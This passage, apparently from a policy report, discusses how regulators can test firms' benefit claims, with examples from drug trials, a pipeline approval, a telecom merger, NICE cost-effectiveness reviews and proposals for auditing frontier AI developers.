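The same tool can look good, harmful or nearly useless depending on the baseline. The comparison with similar hospitals is probably the best of the three, because whatever else changed that year should have affected them too. But it will overstate the benefit if the hospitals that bought the tool were already improving faster. Choosing at random which hospitals get the tool avoids that problem. The firm should name its baseline before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one that gives 1.5.

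The baseline also has to include what other people would do without the approval. Patients would take the older pill, and employers would go on buying from Cigna. A refused firm may also license its technology or sell a narrower version of the product, and any benefit people would get that way isn't attributable to the approval. If a firm has drawn its baseline properly, the sixth question can be answered by subtraction. Regulators ask it separately because firms prefer baselines that assume nobody else would act.

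### When the measure stands in for the benefit

A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Regulators have to use proxies because many outcomes take years to appear, but a proxy can improve while the outcome gets worse.

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two drugs that did suppress them with a placebo. In the results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A company could have correctly claimed that these drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, even though patients taking them were more than twice as likely to die as those on the placebo.

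Wilder and Zhou describe a milder version in AI projects where researchers measure how much people engage with health messages because their health is harder to track. They ask researchers to set out the evidence that links the proxy to people's welfare, because without it the researchers have shown only that people read the messages.

A proxy can also fail because the firm controls it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to decide whether the public needs a proposed gas pipeline. It often relies on contracts, reasoning that customers wouldn't commit to paying for capacity they didn't need. In 2018 it approved Spire STL, a 65-mile pipeline to the St. Louis area. The builder had offered the capacity to anyone, but the only customer to sign was Spire Missouri, a gas utility with the same parent company as the builder, which took 87.5% of it. Everyone agreed that demand for gas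 in the area was flat.

In *Environmental Defense Fund v. FERC* (2021), the D.C. Circuit threw out FERC's approval of the Spire pipeline. The judges accepted that contracts can be evidence of need, but held that FERC couldn't rely on a single contract between affiliates when demand was flat and the agency hadn't found that the pipeline would save money. A contract is good evidence of need when the buyer is spending its own money. Here the parent company stood to profit from the pipeline, and the utility could hope to recover the cost from households, so the contract showed only that the deal suited the Spire group.

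By the time of the ruling, the pipeline had been running for more than a year and the utility had come to depend on it. FERC let it keep operating so that St. Louis wouldn't run short of gas in winter, and approved it again in December 2022. The baseline had changed because closing the pipeline could now leave people without heating, even though they might have been little worse off had it never been built. The time to test the need was therefore before construction.

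### Rewriting a claim about an AI model

"This model will improve health care" has all the faults of the insurance claim at the start of this section. A testable version might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Element | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Who benefits | Patients over 65 who go home after hospital treatment for heart failure |
| Which outcome | Death or an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days |
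| How much | A fall from 20 to 18 per 100 patients, or better |
| By when | During the first year in which a hospital uses the model |
| Compared with what | Similar hospitals using the best tools already on sale |
| What depends on this approval | Hospitals couldn't get the same result from an older model, or from this one if the developer offered it only to hospitals |

The outcome includes deaths because a patient who dies at home doesn't return to hospital, so counting only returns could make a harmful tool look successful. The regulator can use the "how much" row to estimate how big a study to expect. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 18%. It would need more if researchers assigned whole hospitals, rather than individual patients, to use the model or not, because patients in the same hospital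 tend to have similar results.

The last row matters most for a general-purpose model. If giving access to hospitals alone would produce the whole benefit, the benefit supports giving hospitals access but not releasing the model to everyone. Merging firms face the same test when a licence would achieve as much as a merger.

A developer could fairly object that the new claim is much narrower than the old one, and that people will find uses for the model that nobody can list in advance. Some people probably will, but a claim about unknown uses has no outcome to measure and no date by which it could fail. The developer can partly address this by making several claims like the one in the table, each about a use it expects to be common.

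### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evidence must be about the same thing as the claim. If a model scores 95% on medical exam questions, that supports the claim that it answers exam questions well. If doctors diagnose written cases more accurately when they use the model, that supports the claim that it helps doctors diagnose written cases. A small pilot on one ward can show that nurses can use it. None of these results shows that patients live longer, though each gives some reason to run a study that could test whether they do.

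*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers to see how often researchers make this kind of leap. The papers proposed AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal, for purposes such as disaster response and public health. Only 28 reported any real-world use or small-scale test, and five of those described use in the field. 82 papers didn't name a place where the system would operate, so it would be hard to say who was supposed to benefit. The survey relied on titles and abstracts, and AI models did some of the sorting, so a few papers may contain more than it found. Still, most of this research can't support a claim that anyone has benefited.

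A firm whose evidence falls short of its claim can run a better study or make a smaller claim. The regulator should accept either, but not an exam score as evidence for a claim about patients.

### How firms inflate a benefit

Even a claim with all six elements can contain a padded number. Suppose a developer says that its model is worth $100 million a year to a group of hospitals, made up as follows:

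- $40 million of staff time saved
- $40 million in lower running costs
- $10 million in lower payments to suppliers, because the model helps the hospitals bargain
- $10 million in licence fees that the hospitals pay the developer

The running costs fell because the hospitals needed less staff time, so the developer has counted the same $40 million twice. The $10 million from suppliers is a transfer, which the hospitals gain and the suppliers lose, just as some of Anthem's savings would have come from doctors. A regulator that protects only hospitals might count it, but one responsible for everyone shouldn't. The licence fees shouldn't count because they are the developer's revenue, and a benefit claim is about people other than the firm.

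That leaves $40 million. If a rival's product at the same price would have saved the hospitals $30 million of staff time, the attributable benefit is $10 million, a tenth of what the developer claimed. Each figure on the developer's list could still be accurate. The regulator could find most of these faults without the developer's private data, but it would need that data to check whether the model saved $40 million of staff time.

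## Getting the evidence from the firm

The developer of the hospital model has now stated its claim precisely, and the regulator asks for every study of the model's effect on patients. The developer sends one study with a good result and mentions no others. The regulator can't tell from this whether it is the only study or whether the developer left out others with bad results.

### What silence tells a regulator

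Suppose that the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent). Each firm knows the quality of its own product and can prove it for free. It can stay silent but it can't lie, and it wants the regulator to think as highly of the product as possible. If the regulator starts by assuming that silent firms are average, the following happens:

1. Silence counts as 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 discloses.
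2. The silent firms now lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. Once the regulator notices this, silence counts as 0.25.
3. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose, which brings the average of the silent firms down to 0.125.
4. The average keeps halving until only a firm with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by speaking.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of it in *Good News and Bad News*, giving regulated firms and their regulators as an example. Sanford Grossman made much the same argument at about the same time. On this account, if a regulator assumes the worst about whatever a firm withholds, the firm will hand over its evidence voluntarily, so the regulator needs no power to demand documents.

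Real firms withhold a lot of evidence, so some of the assumptions behind full disclosure must be wrong. One is that proof is free. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure costs a firm the equivalent of 0.1 in quality, and firms below some level t stay silent. Silent firms then average t/2, so a firm at t gains t/2 by disclosing. That gain covers the cost only if t is at least 0.2, so the bottom fifth of firms will stay silent.

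A more serious problem is that a firm may have no evidence. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which a drug agency usually can't. A regulator is in much the same position as the investors in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), who don't know whether a silent manager is hiding information or has none.

Say that a firm has evidence with probability p, whatever the quality of its product. Silent firms are then a mixture. Some have no evidence, and their quality averages 0.5. Others are hiding a result below a threshold t, and their quality averages t/2. A firm whose result is exactly t should be indifferent between showing it and staying silent, so t must equal the average quality of all the silent firms:

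t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

This simplifies to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

| Chance that a firm has evidence (p) | It hides results below (t) | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Even when 99% of firms have evidence, the worst 9% of results stay hidden. The regulator in this model already takes into account that silent firms may be hiding bad results. When 90% of firms have evidence, it rates every silent firm at 0.24, which is right on average. But the firms that are hiding results average 0.12, and the ones with no evidence average 0.5. The regulator therefore overrates the firms that are hiding results and underrates the ones with no evidence. It can't correct this by drawing better inferences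 from silence, because it can't tell the two groups apart.

The regulator can do better by raising p, the probability that the firm has a result. If a public register lists every trial when it starts, a firm can't later claim that a trial never took place. If the law requires a particular test, every firm that applies has a result. In both cases the firm can no longer excuse its silence by saying it has no evidence, and unravelling then brings out much of what it holds.

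Firms have other excuses for silence. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive, so he can stay silent about a bad result and let the buyer suppose the test was inconclusive. Old evidence gives firms another reason to stay silent. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which models evidence about something that keeps changing, firms with fresh evidence pay to have its date certified, while those with stale evidence keep quiet. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of an undated test of an AI model, which may describe a version the developer has since replaced.

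Occasionally a firm reveals that it has been withholding information. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Koan Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider managers who say nothing until investors hear bad news from another source, and who then release information they must have had all along, showing that things aren't quite so bad.

An *adverse inference* is the conclusion that missing evidence is unfavourable. If the firm bears the burden of persuasion, its silence already leaves the claim unproven, so the regulator may not need the inference. The inference matters more when the regulator bears the burden, as it would under most of the American AI proposals. The firm can then stay silent without weakening its case, unless the law lets the regulator hold the silence against it. But the inference is only fair if the firm could have produced the evidence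 and knew that the regulator wanted it. Otherwise the regulator would be punishing firms for not having studies that nobody asked them to run.

### Rivals and trusting readers

A regulator can also get evidence from people who want the firm to fail. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a decision-maker who isn't especially sceptical can still reach the right answer if the parties' interests conflict enough, because each side wants to reveal what the other would like to hide. In the lead pigment case, competitors were the obvious people to ask about alternatives.

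A regulator can rely on a rival for evidence only if the rival has it, and no rival knows about a trial that a drug company ran in private. The rival's interests must also differ from the firm's in a way that gives it a reason to expose false claims. Competitors may welcome a merger that raises prices, because they can then raise their own, and oppose one that lets the merged firm charge less. Rival AI developers might eagerly criticize each other's models, but none of them gains by showing that advanced models in general do less good than the industry claims.

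People are also worse at interpreting silence than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to share it with another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players' beliefs about how the others would react were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

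Agency staff have more experience than players in a laboratory, but they get little feedback because they never learn about the studies that firms successfully hide. Relying on their suspicion is less safe than giving them a rule, such as treating every registered trial without a result as a failure until the firm shows otherwise.

### What journals published about antidepressants

Drug companies send trial results to the FDA and also publish them in medical journals, where doctors read them. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the two sources for twelve antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then searched the journals for each trial. For the older drugs, they had to use paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information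 requests.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as a success instead | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 successes (94%). The FDA, which had all 74 trials, counted 38 successes (51%).

In the 11 trials in the fourth column, the drug being tested hadn't beaten the placebo on the outcome the company had named in advance as the main one. The articles presented a better result as if it were the main finding, and nine of them left out the failed outcome.

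Selective reporting also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often measure a drug's *effect size* by dividing its average advantage over placebo by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full set of trials. For individual drugs, the published effect was between 11% and 69% larger than the effect in the full data. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so in this case selective reporting exaggerated a real benefit. The exaggeration still matters to a doctor deciding whether the benefit justifies the side effects.

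Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavorable results or journals had rejected them. Either way, doctors got a false picture. The FDA avoided this because it had required companies to register their trials and fix their methods beforehand, then report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data.

Public registration of trials became a common requirement in 2005, and in 2007 Congress required companies to report the results of many trials publicly. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the earlier paper in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants to see whether reporting had improved. Journals had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The inflation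 of the effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

The improvement is smaller than it sounds. The newer drugs had a weaker effect (0.24 in the FDA's data), so journals still exaggerated it by about a fifth, compared with a third before. Four drugs are also very few, and one of them, vilazodone, accounts for much of what was still missing. The FDA's files contain seven vilazodone trials, but journals published only the two positive ones. The update gives no public register number for any of the other five, probably because they began before registration was normal. A doctor searching the journals would have found only the two successes, while the FDA knew the results of all seven trials when it approved the drug.

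### The tools

*Pre-registration* means recording a study's design and outcome measures before its results are known. A specific record makes it easy to spot switched outcomes, like those in the 11 antidepressant articles. An outcome recorded only as "improvement in depression" would leave a company free to choose among several questionnaires and dates. The record should include one questionnaire, one date, the number of patients the study will enrol, the plan for analysing the results, and any later changes.

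A company can still register a study and withhold the result, or not register it at all, so the regulator also needs to require companies to submit all their studies. Turner and colleagues describe the FDA's registration duty as covering trials that a company intends to use to support its application, and a company might not intend to use a trial that went badly. A safer duty would cover every study of the product, including those the company stopped early, ran abroad or paid a university to do. Someone senior at the company should sign a statement that the list is complete. The buyer in Milgrom's model could check this statement, but a regulator can't, so there needs to be a penalty for signing a false one.

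A regulator can also receive more evidence than it can read. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few pieces of information, and the seller picks the most favourable ones. The buyer's best response is to assume that everything else is no better than the worst item shown, but to do this the buyer must know how many items there are. The FDA deals with this by using its registrations to make a table of all the studies. If a firm has run ten trials, one page listing them all with their main results makes unfavourable results harder to hide than 10,000 pages about the best two.

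The regulator should ask for raw data as well as summaries. In a summary, the company may report that patients improved by four points on average without mentioning that it left out the third of them who dropped out. With a record for each patient, the regulator's own statisticians can see who is missing from the average.

Studies won't show what the firm plans to do, such as how it would respond if the regulator refused approval. Evidence of its plans is in budgets, emails and board papers, which nobody wrote with the regulator in mind. The regulator should request these in terms narrow enough for the firm to follow but wide enough to include documents that weaken its case, for example "everything the board received since January about entering this market without the merger". The regulator should also order the firm early on to stop deleting files.

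If nobody wrote down a decision not to run a study, the firm's documents won't reveal it, but interviews sometimes can. An official can ask the scientists which studies they considered and dropped, and why. For example, three people might separately remember that the marketing department objected to a comparison with the older pill.

All these tools depend on the regulator asking the right question. With a whistleblower channel, an employee who knows about a hidden result can report it without being asked. The employee may be mistaken or angry, so a tip is better treated as a reason to request particular files than as proof. Few employees will take the risk unless they are protected from dismissal and can report anonymously.

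Penalties for false statements support all the other tools, but they are weak by themselves. Suppose hiding a bad trial is worth $1 billion to a firm and the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion to make hiding it unprofitable. If a register and a whistleblower channel raise the chance to 50%, a fine just over $2 billion is enough. Personal liability for whoever signs the statement also helps, since that person bears the punishment but doesn't collect the $1 billion.

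### What AT&T's own files showed

In March 2011, AT&T, the second-largest mobile operator in the United States, agreed to buy T-Mobile USA, the fourth-largest, for $39 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to approve the transfer of T-Mobile's radio licences, and the companies had to show that the transfer would serve the public interest. AT&T's best-known claim was that the purchase would let it extend its new 4G network to 97% of Americans, instead of stopping at about 80%.

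The claim was fairly precise, with an outcome, a number and a baseline. But the baseline rested on AT&T's own intentions, which no outsider could observe. The FCC demanded internal documents, and its staff compared them with AT&T's public statements. In an analysis released that November, the staff concluded that AT&T would probably have gone well beyond 80% without the merger, because it had to compete with Verizon. Most of the promised benefit therefore did not depend on the merger. The staff also rejected AT&T's claim that the deal would create jobs, because some of the company's projected savings would come from cutting them.

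In August, AT&T's lawyers accidentally revealed an important figure by filing a letter without removing all the confidential parts. According to the letter, expanding coverage from 80% to 97% would cost about $3.8 billion, a tenth of the $39 billion AT&T was offering for T-Mobile. AT&T replied that the expansion wouldn't pay for itself without the merger. That argument had some basis, because a company with more customers can spread the cost of a rural mast across more people. But once the figure was public, people could reasonably ask why AT&T needed such a large purchase to make the expansion worthwhile.

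AT&T called the staff analysis one-sided, and nobody ever tested it in a hearing. The company withdrew its application before the analysis came out, the commissioners never voted on the merits, and AT&T dropped the deal in December with a Justice Department lawsuit also pending. What happened next mostly supports the staff. In November 2012, AT&T announced that its 4G network would reach 300 million people by the end of 2014, which was about 94% of the population, without T-Mobile. (AT&T had been buying other radio spectrum in the meantime, so this isn't a clean test of what it would have done in 2011.)

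### What governments can demand from AI developers

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions, and it can fine a developer for false or misleading answers. Under Article 92, it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can use these testing powers to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer is complying when the documents aren't enough.

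By late November, the Commission had used only the milder power, sending developers questions. It makes sense to start there, since a regulator needs to know what evidence exists before it can decide what to test. But it meant the Commission still depended on the developers' own accounts.

Better access wouldn't solve everything. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers make many judgement calls that look like technical details in their reports. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused a task, which left it unclear whether Astra could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so it was more likely to overestimate the danger than to miss it. That choice is cautious in a test of risk, but it would inflate the benefit in a test of usefulness, because a patient gets no help from a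 model that refuses.

OpenAI disclosed how it counted refusals, but Martino Lena notes that nothing obliged it to present this as a choice. She wants the Commission to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices, so that each developer has to say what it chose and why. This would provide some of the benefits of pre-registration, especially if developers had to fill in the list before running the tests.

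Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request only the information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The Act doesn't require a model to benefit anyone, so a developer could reasonably object to a request for all its studies of whether the model helps patients.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a description of how they manage catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and send it summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects certain employees who report dangers, and requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous reporting channel.

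*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because the companies have much of the expertise, and it gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. Verification is the less developed part. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and the report says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

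SB 53's penalties are modest too. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and the law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue is over $500 million, so a large developer's fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. By the arithmetic for hidden drug trials, that won't deter a developer with much to hide. A penalty may still matter to a company that cares about its reputation, because the state would have to publicly accuse it of misleading people. Like the EU's rules, SB 53 doesn't require any evidence of benefit.

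### Letting auditors in

An auditor outside the government could also examine a developer's evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels describe how much an auditor can see and how far others can rely on the result.

| Level | Length | What auditors would see | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Run their own tests and interview key staff |
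| 2 | Months or longer | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents | Repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the audited model is the one on sale |
| 3 | Several years | The full inner workings of all models, with detailed logs | Look into anything that worries them |
| 4 | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management in full | Detect deliberate deception |

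The proposal recommends level 1, which is about the best that developers allow today, as a minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, its authors thought level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it, but levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing. They acknowledge, though, that audits at levels 1 and 2 are less likely to catch fraud than honest mistakes.

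One of their warnings closely resembles the antidepressant problem. A developer has several models, including early versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. An auditor might find that the best-known version behaves well and never hear about a worse one. The findings would be accurate, as the published antidepressant trials mostly were, but would give the wrong impression of the company.

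Computing records could partly fill the role of a trial register. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing, so if a company can't account for a large share of its hardware's time, auditors have a reason to ask how the hardware was used. The records would be less useful for finding a hidden study of whether the model helps hospital patients, because such a study might need only a few laptops. Auditors would also need a list of studies to check benefit claims.

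In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would accept embedded evaluators, people from other organizations who work inside the developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could learn things that a document request would miss, such as which tests the staff discussed and then dropped.

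The companies can still decide what the promise means. Martino Lena points out that days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access. She accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but doesn't think regulators should have to depend on that. In early November, she described Anthropic's pledge as a commitment and didn't report any evaluators at work. The accord that both companies signed with Trump later in September does set a deadline of the end of December for hiring external auditors. The non-profit evaluator METR has already examined one of Anthropic's risk reports.

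Evaluators' freedom to report to the government is as important as their access to the evidence. If they have agreed to report only to the company, the regulator is no better informed than before. Anthropic's draft bill would partly address this by requiring outside evaluators to report imminent catastrophic risks, but it would not require them to report that a claimed benefit is missing. Hungary has instead proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers, and those teams would presumably answer to a public authority.

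### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what they show and to whom. A rival could copy a training method, and a criminal could use a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen. Each extra person with access gives spies another target to bribe or hack.

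The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is confidential access. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. In the T-Mobile case, the FCC let outside lawyers and experts working for AT&T's opponents read confidential files, on condition that they didn't pass them on to their clients. This gave the FCC some of the benefit of having opponents examine the evidence, without revealing AT&T's plans to its rivals. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system might summarize the material for the auditors. This needs caution if the developer supplies the system, because the summary is then another document from the firm.

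Security objections are stronger against handing over copies than against letting people look, since an evaluator can test a model on the developer's own computers. Much of the evidence for a benefit also isn't dangerous. For example, a table showing how many heart-failure patients returned to hospital won't help anyone build a weapon, though it may embarrass the developer and the patients' privacy must be protected.

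Confidential access keeps the public from seeing the evidence. The FDA had all 74 antidepressant trials, but for years doctors prescribed the drugs based on the 51 published in journals. A regulator that reads evidence in private should therefore publish at least a list of the studies and their main results, and say what it has left out and why.

Confidential access also makes a firm's silence easier to interpret. A firm with a bad result can claim trade secrecy just as a firm with a real secret can, much as either could claim to have no evidence. In the example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of firms stayed silent. If a secure reading room cuts that cost to 0.01, only the bottom fiftieth stay silent. A developer that refuses even confidential access will find it much harder to blame secrecy, and the regulator can more fairly conclude that the missing evidence is unfavourable.

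## Checking the evidence independently

Suppose the developer of the hospital model has handed over everything the regulator asked for: a trial, a spreadsheet that uses the trial's results to estimate the money saved, test scores, and a survey in which nurses said they were satisfied. Any of these could still be wrong. The regulator can check them in four ways, listed from cheapest to most expensive.

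| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the firm's documents with each other | Arithmetic errors, switched outcomes, figures that can't all be true | A false figure that the firm repeats consistently | Always, because it takes days |
| Re-analyse the firm's data or economic model | Coding errors, convenient assumptions, patients left out of the average | Anything the firm measured badly or never measured | When the result depends on disputed choices |
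| Run the firm's tests again | Scores that depend on the set-up or on a lucky run | A test that measures the wrong thing | When the test is cheap and the regulator can get the product |
| Run a new independent study | The wrong comparison, the wrong participants, the wrong outcome | Rare or slow effects, and changes in later versions of the product | When a remaining doubt could change an expensive decision |

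How far to go depends on what a mistake would cost. Say the regulator is inclined to approve the hospital model but thinks there is a 20% chance that it does nothing for patients, in which case hospitals would waste $50 million on it. The expected loss is $10 million. A re-analysis that costs $200,000 and exposes half of all useless products would save $5 million on average, so it is a bargain. A $40 million trial isn't worth running, even if it would expose every useless product. But if hospitals would spend $1 billion on the model, the expected loss is $200 million and the trial looks cheap. (This leaves out the patients who would have to wait for a model that works, so the trial should win by a wide margin before the regulator orders it.)

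Comparing documents finds fewer outright errors than one might expect. *Analysis of health economics assessment reports for pharmaceuticals in France* examined 19 models that companies had submitted to the French authorities. The official reviewers had reported four programming errors, three of them serious, in three of the models, and none in the other 16. A model with no programming errors can still rest on assumptions that nobody outside the company would choose.

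### How NICE takes a company's model apart

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells the National Health Service in England which new treatments are worth paying for. The company submits its trials and an economic model that projects costs and health. An outside group, usually from a university, then questions the company, updates the company's search for studies and changes doubtful assumptions in the model to see how much they affect the result. A NICE committee reads the company's submission and the group's critique, and hears from doctors and patients, before it decides.

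The result is a cost per *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), where one QALY is a year of life in full health:

cost per QALY = extra cost of the new treatment ÷ extra QALYs it provides

If a drug costs £2,000 more per patient than the old treatment and adds 0.1 QALYs, the ratio is £20,000 per QALY. NICE used to accept ratios up to a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000, which it raised to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026.

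In *Cenegermin for Treating Neurotrophic Keratitis*, Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues (2019) describe their review of eye drops under the older range. The drops treat a rare disease in which the surface of the eye loses feeling and stops healing. In two trials, about 70% to 74% of patients had healed after eight weeks on the drops, which was 31 percentage points more than with a liquid resembling artificial tears in one trial and 40 points more in the other. The reviewers accepted these results but objected to the company's model, which extrapolated the eight-week results over the rest of the patients' lives.

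According to the company, the drops would give each patient an extra 0.08 QALYs, or about a month of full health, and save the health service £21,549. But the company had assumed that patients who didn't heal at first would never heal, and that they would see a specialist up to ten times a month until they died. Every visit the drops prevented counted as a saving, so assuming more visits made the claimed saving larger.

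| Version of the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Company's first model | Saves £21,549 per patient |
| The same, with fewer specialist visits | £22,737 per QALY |
| The same, with errors in quality-of-life scores and treatment costs also corrected | £128,453 per QALY |
| Company's second model, with the reviewers' changes | £302,717 per QALY |

The company suggested the lower number of visits after the reviewers questioned the original one. That change alone raised the extra cost of the drops over artificial tears by about £23,000 per patient. The cost per QALY gained was sensitive to such changes because the health gain was small. When a treatment adds only 0.08 QALYs, every extra £1,000 of cost raises the ratio by £12,500.

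In the company's second model, patients could heal on ordinary treatment but still saw a specialist twice a month, or about 450 times over a lifetime. Healed patients also kept using artificial tears, contact lenses and drops made from their own blood for the rest of their lives. The reviewers stopped all three a year after healing and made first-year costs the same whether or not a patient had healed. These changes produced the £302,717.

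The reviewers found some of the worst problems by comparing the company's figures with each other. The company had surveyed 12 experts, who thought on average that artificial tears would heal 77% of patients, but its model used 38%. If the experts were right, a much cheaper treatment worked about as well as the new drops. Otherwise, the company shouldn't have used their other answers in its model. The company also combined the experts' answers in a way that allowed a patient's chance of healing to exceed 100%.

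The company had also calculated a 97.6% probability that the drops were good value at £20,000 per QALY, but it had varied only a few of the model's inputs and assumed the model's structure was correct. A more informative calculation by the company counted only the first five years instead of a lifetime. It gave a ratio of £127,390 per QALY, so the case for the drops depended on later years that no trial had covered.

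The company maintained that its first model was simple but sound, and Fleeman and colleagues were defending their own work. They didn't claim that £302,717 was correct, though, because they thought both models were too flawed to give a reliable figure. iMTA (2025), a Dutch research institute that does such reviews, explains that reviewers sometimes go further and decline to give a preferred figure at all, because it could create a false impression of reliability. The NICE committee didn't need a precise figure to conclude that the ratio was probably above its usual range, and in July 2018 it declined to recommend the drops.

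No re-analysis could have supplied the missing evidence. Only 34 patients in the trials had received the version of the drops on sale, and follow-up after the first eight weeks was patchy. The reviewers could show that the long-term savings the company claimed were unsupported, but not what the real savings would be.

This kind of review takes time, so it helps to start with the assumptions that affect the result most. NICE's slides for a 2025 meeting about the Alzheimer's drug donanemab sorted the disputed points by how much they changed the reviewers' cost-effectiveness ratio. Three points, including how long the drug's effects last and what it costs to give the infusions, could each change the ratio by more than £10,000 per QALY. A regulator can do the same with almost any model by changing one assumption at a time and disputing only those that could change its decision.

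### Whether it matters who paid for the analysis

Industry-funded analyses tend to report more favorable results, so the eye drops may not have been an unusually bad case. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared 8,192 published analyses, 2,437 of which had at least some industry funding. Of the industry-funded analyses, 78% put the product's cost below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65% of the others. After adjusting for the disease and the type of study, the odds of a result below $50,000 were about twice as high with industry funding.

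Among analyses in which the new product worked better but cost more, those funded by industry reported a cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) about 33% lower than the others. A product estimated at $60,000 per QALY without industry funding would come out at about $40,000 with it, which could easily change a decision.

This doesn't prove that companies distort their analyses. A company may simply pay for studies of products that it already expects to be good value. Xie and Zhou also couldn't check whether each study had compared the product with a sensible alternative. But another of their findings suggests that the analysts' choices matter. The gap was clear among analyses that relied on models, whereas those based directly on patients in a trial showed no significant gap. Someone building a model has many inputs to choose from, while someone analysing a registered trial has fewer.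 (There were also fewer trial-based analyses, which makes a gap harder to detect.)

Canadian reviewers provide a better test because they re-analysed the companies' own submissions, so any difference can't come from companies choosing better products to study. According to *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, manufacturers' cost-effectiveness ratios for 73 uses of cancer drugs averaged $134,241 per QALY. The reviewers' ranges for the same uses ran, on average, from $166,382 to $365,018. Only 19 of the manufacturers' 73 figures fell inside the reviewers' range, and most of the rest were below it.

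The reviewers may sometimes have been too strict, and the width of their ranges shows how unsure they were. Still, if the manufacturers had made only honest mistakes, about as many of their figures should have been too high as too low.

Company-funded studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, were even more uniform. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every one reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's statin, including in comparisons with competing statins. Those conclusions can't all be right, because rival statins can't all be better value than each other.

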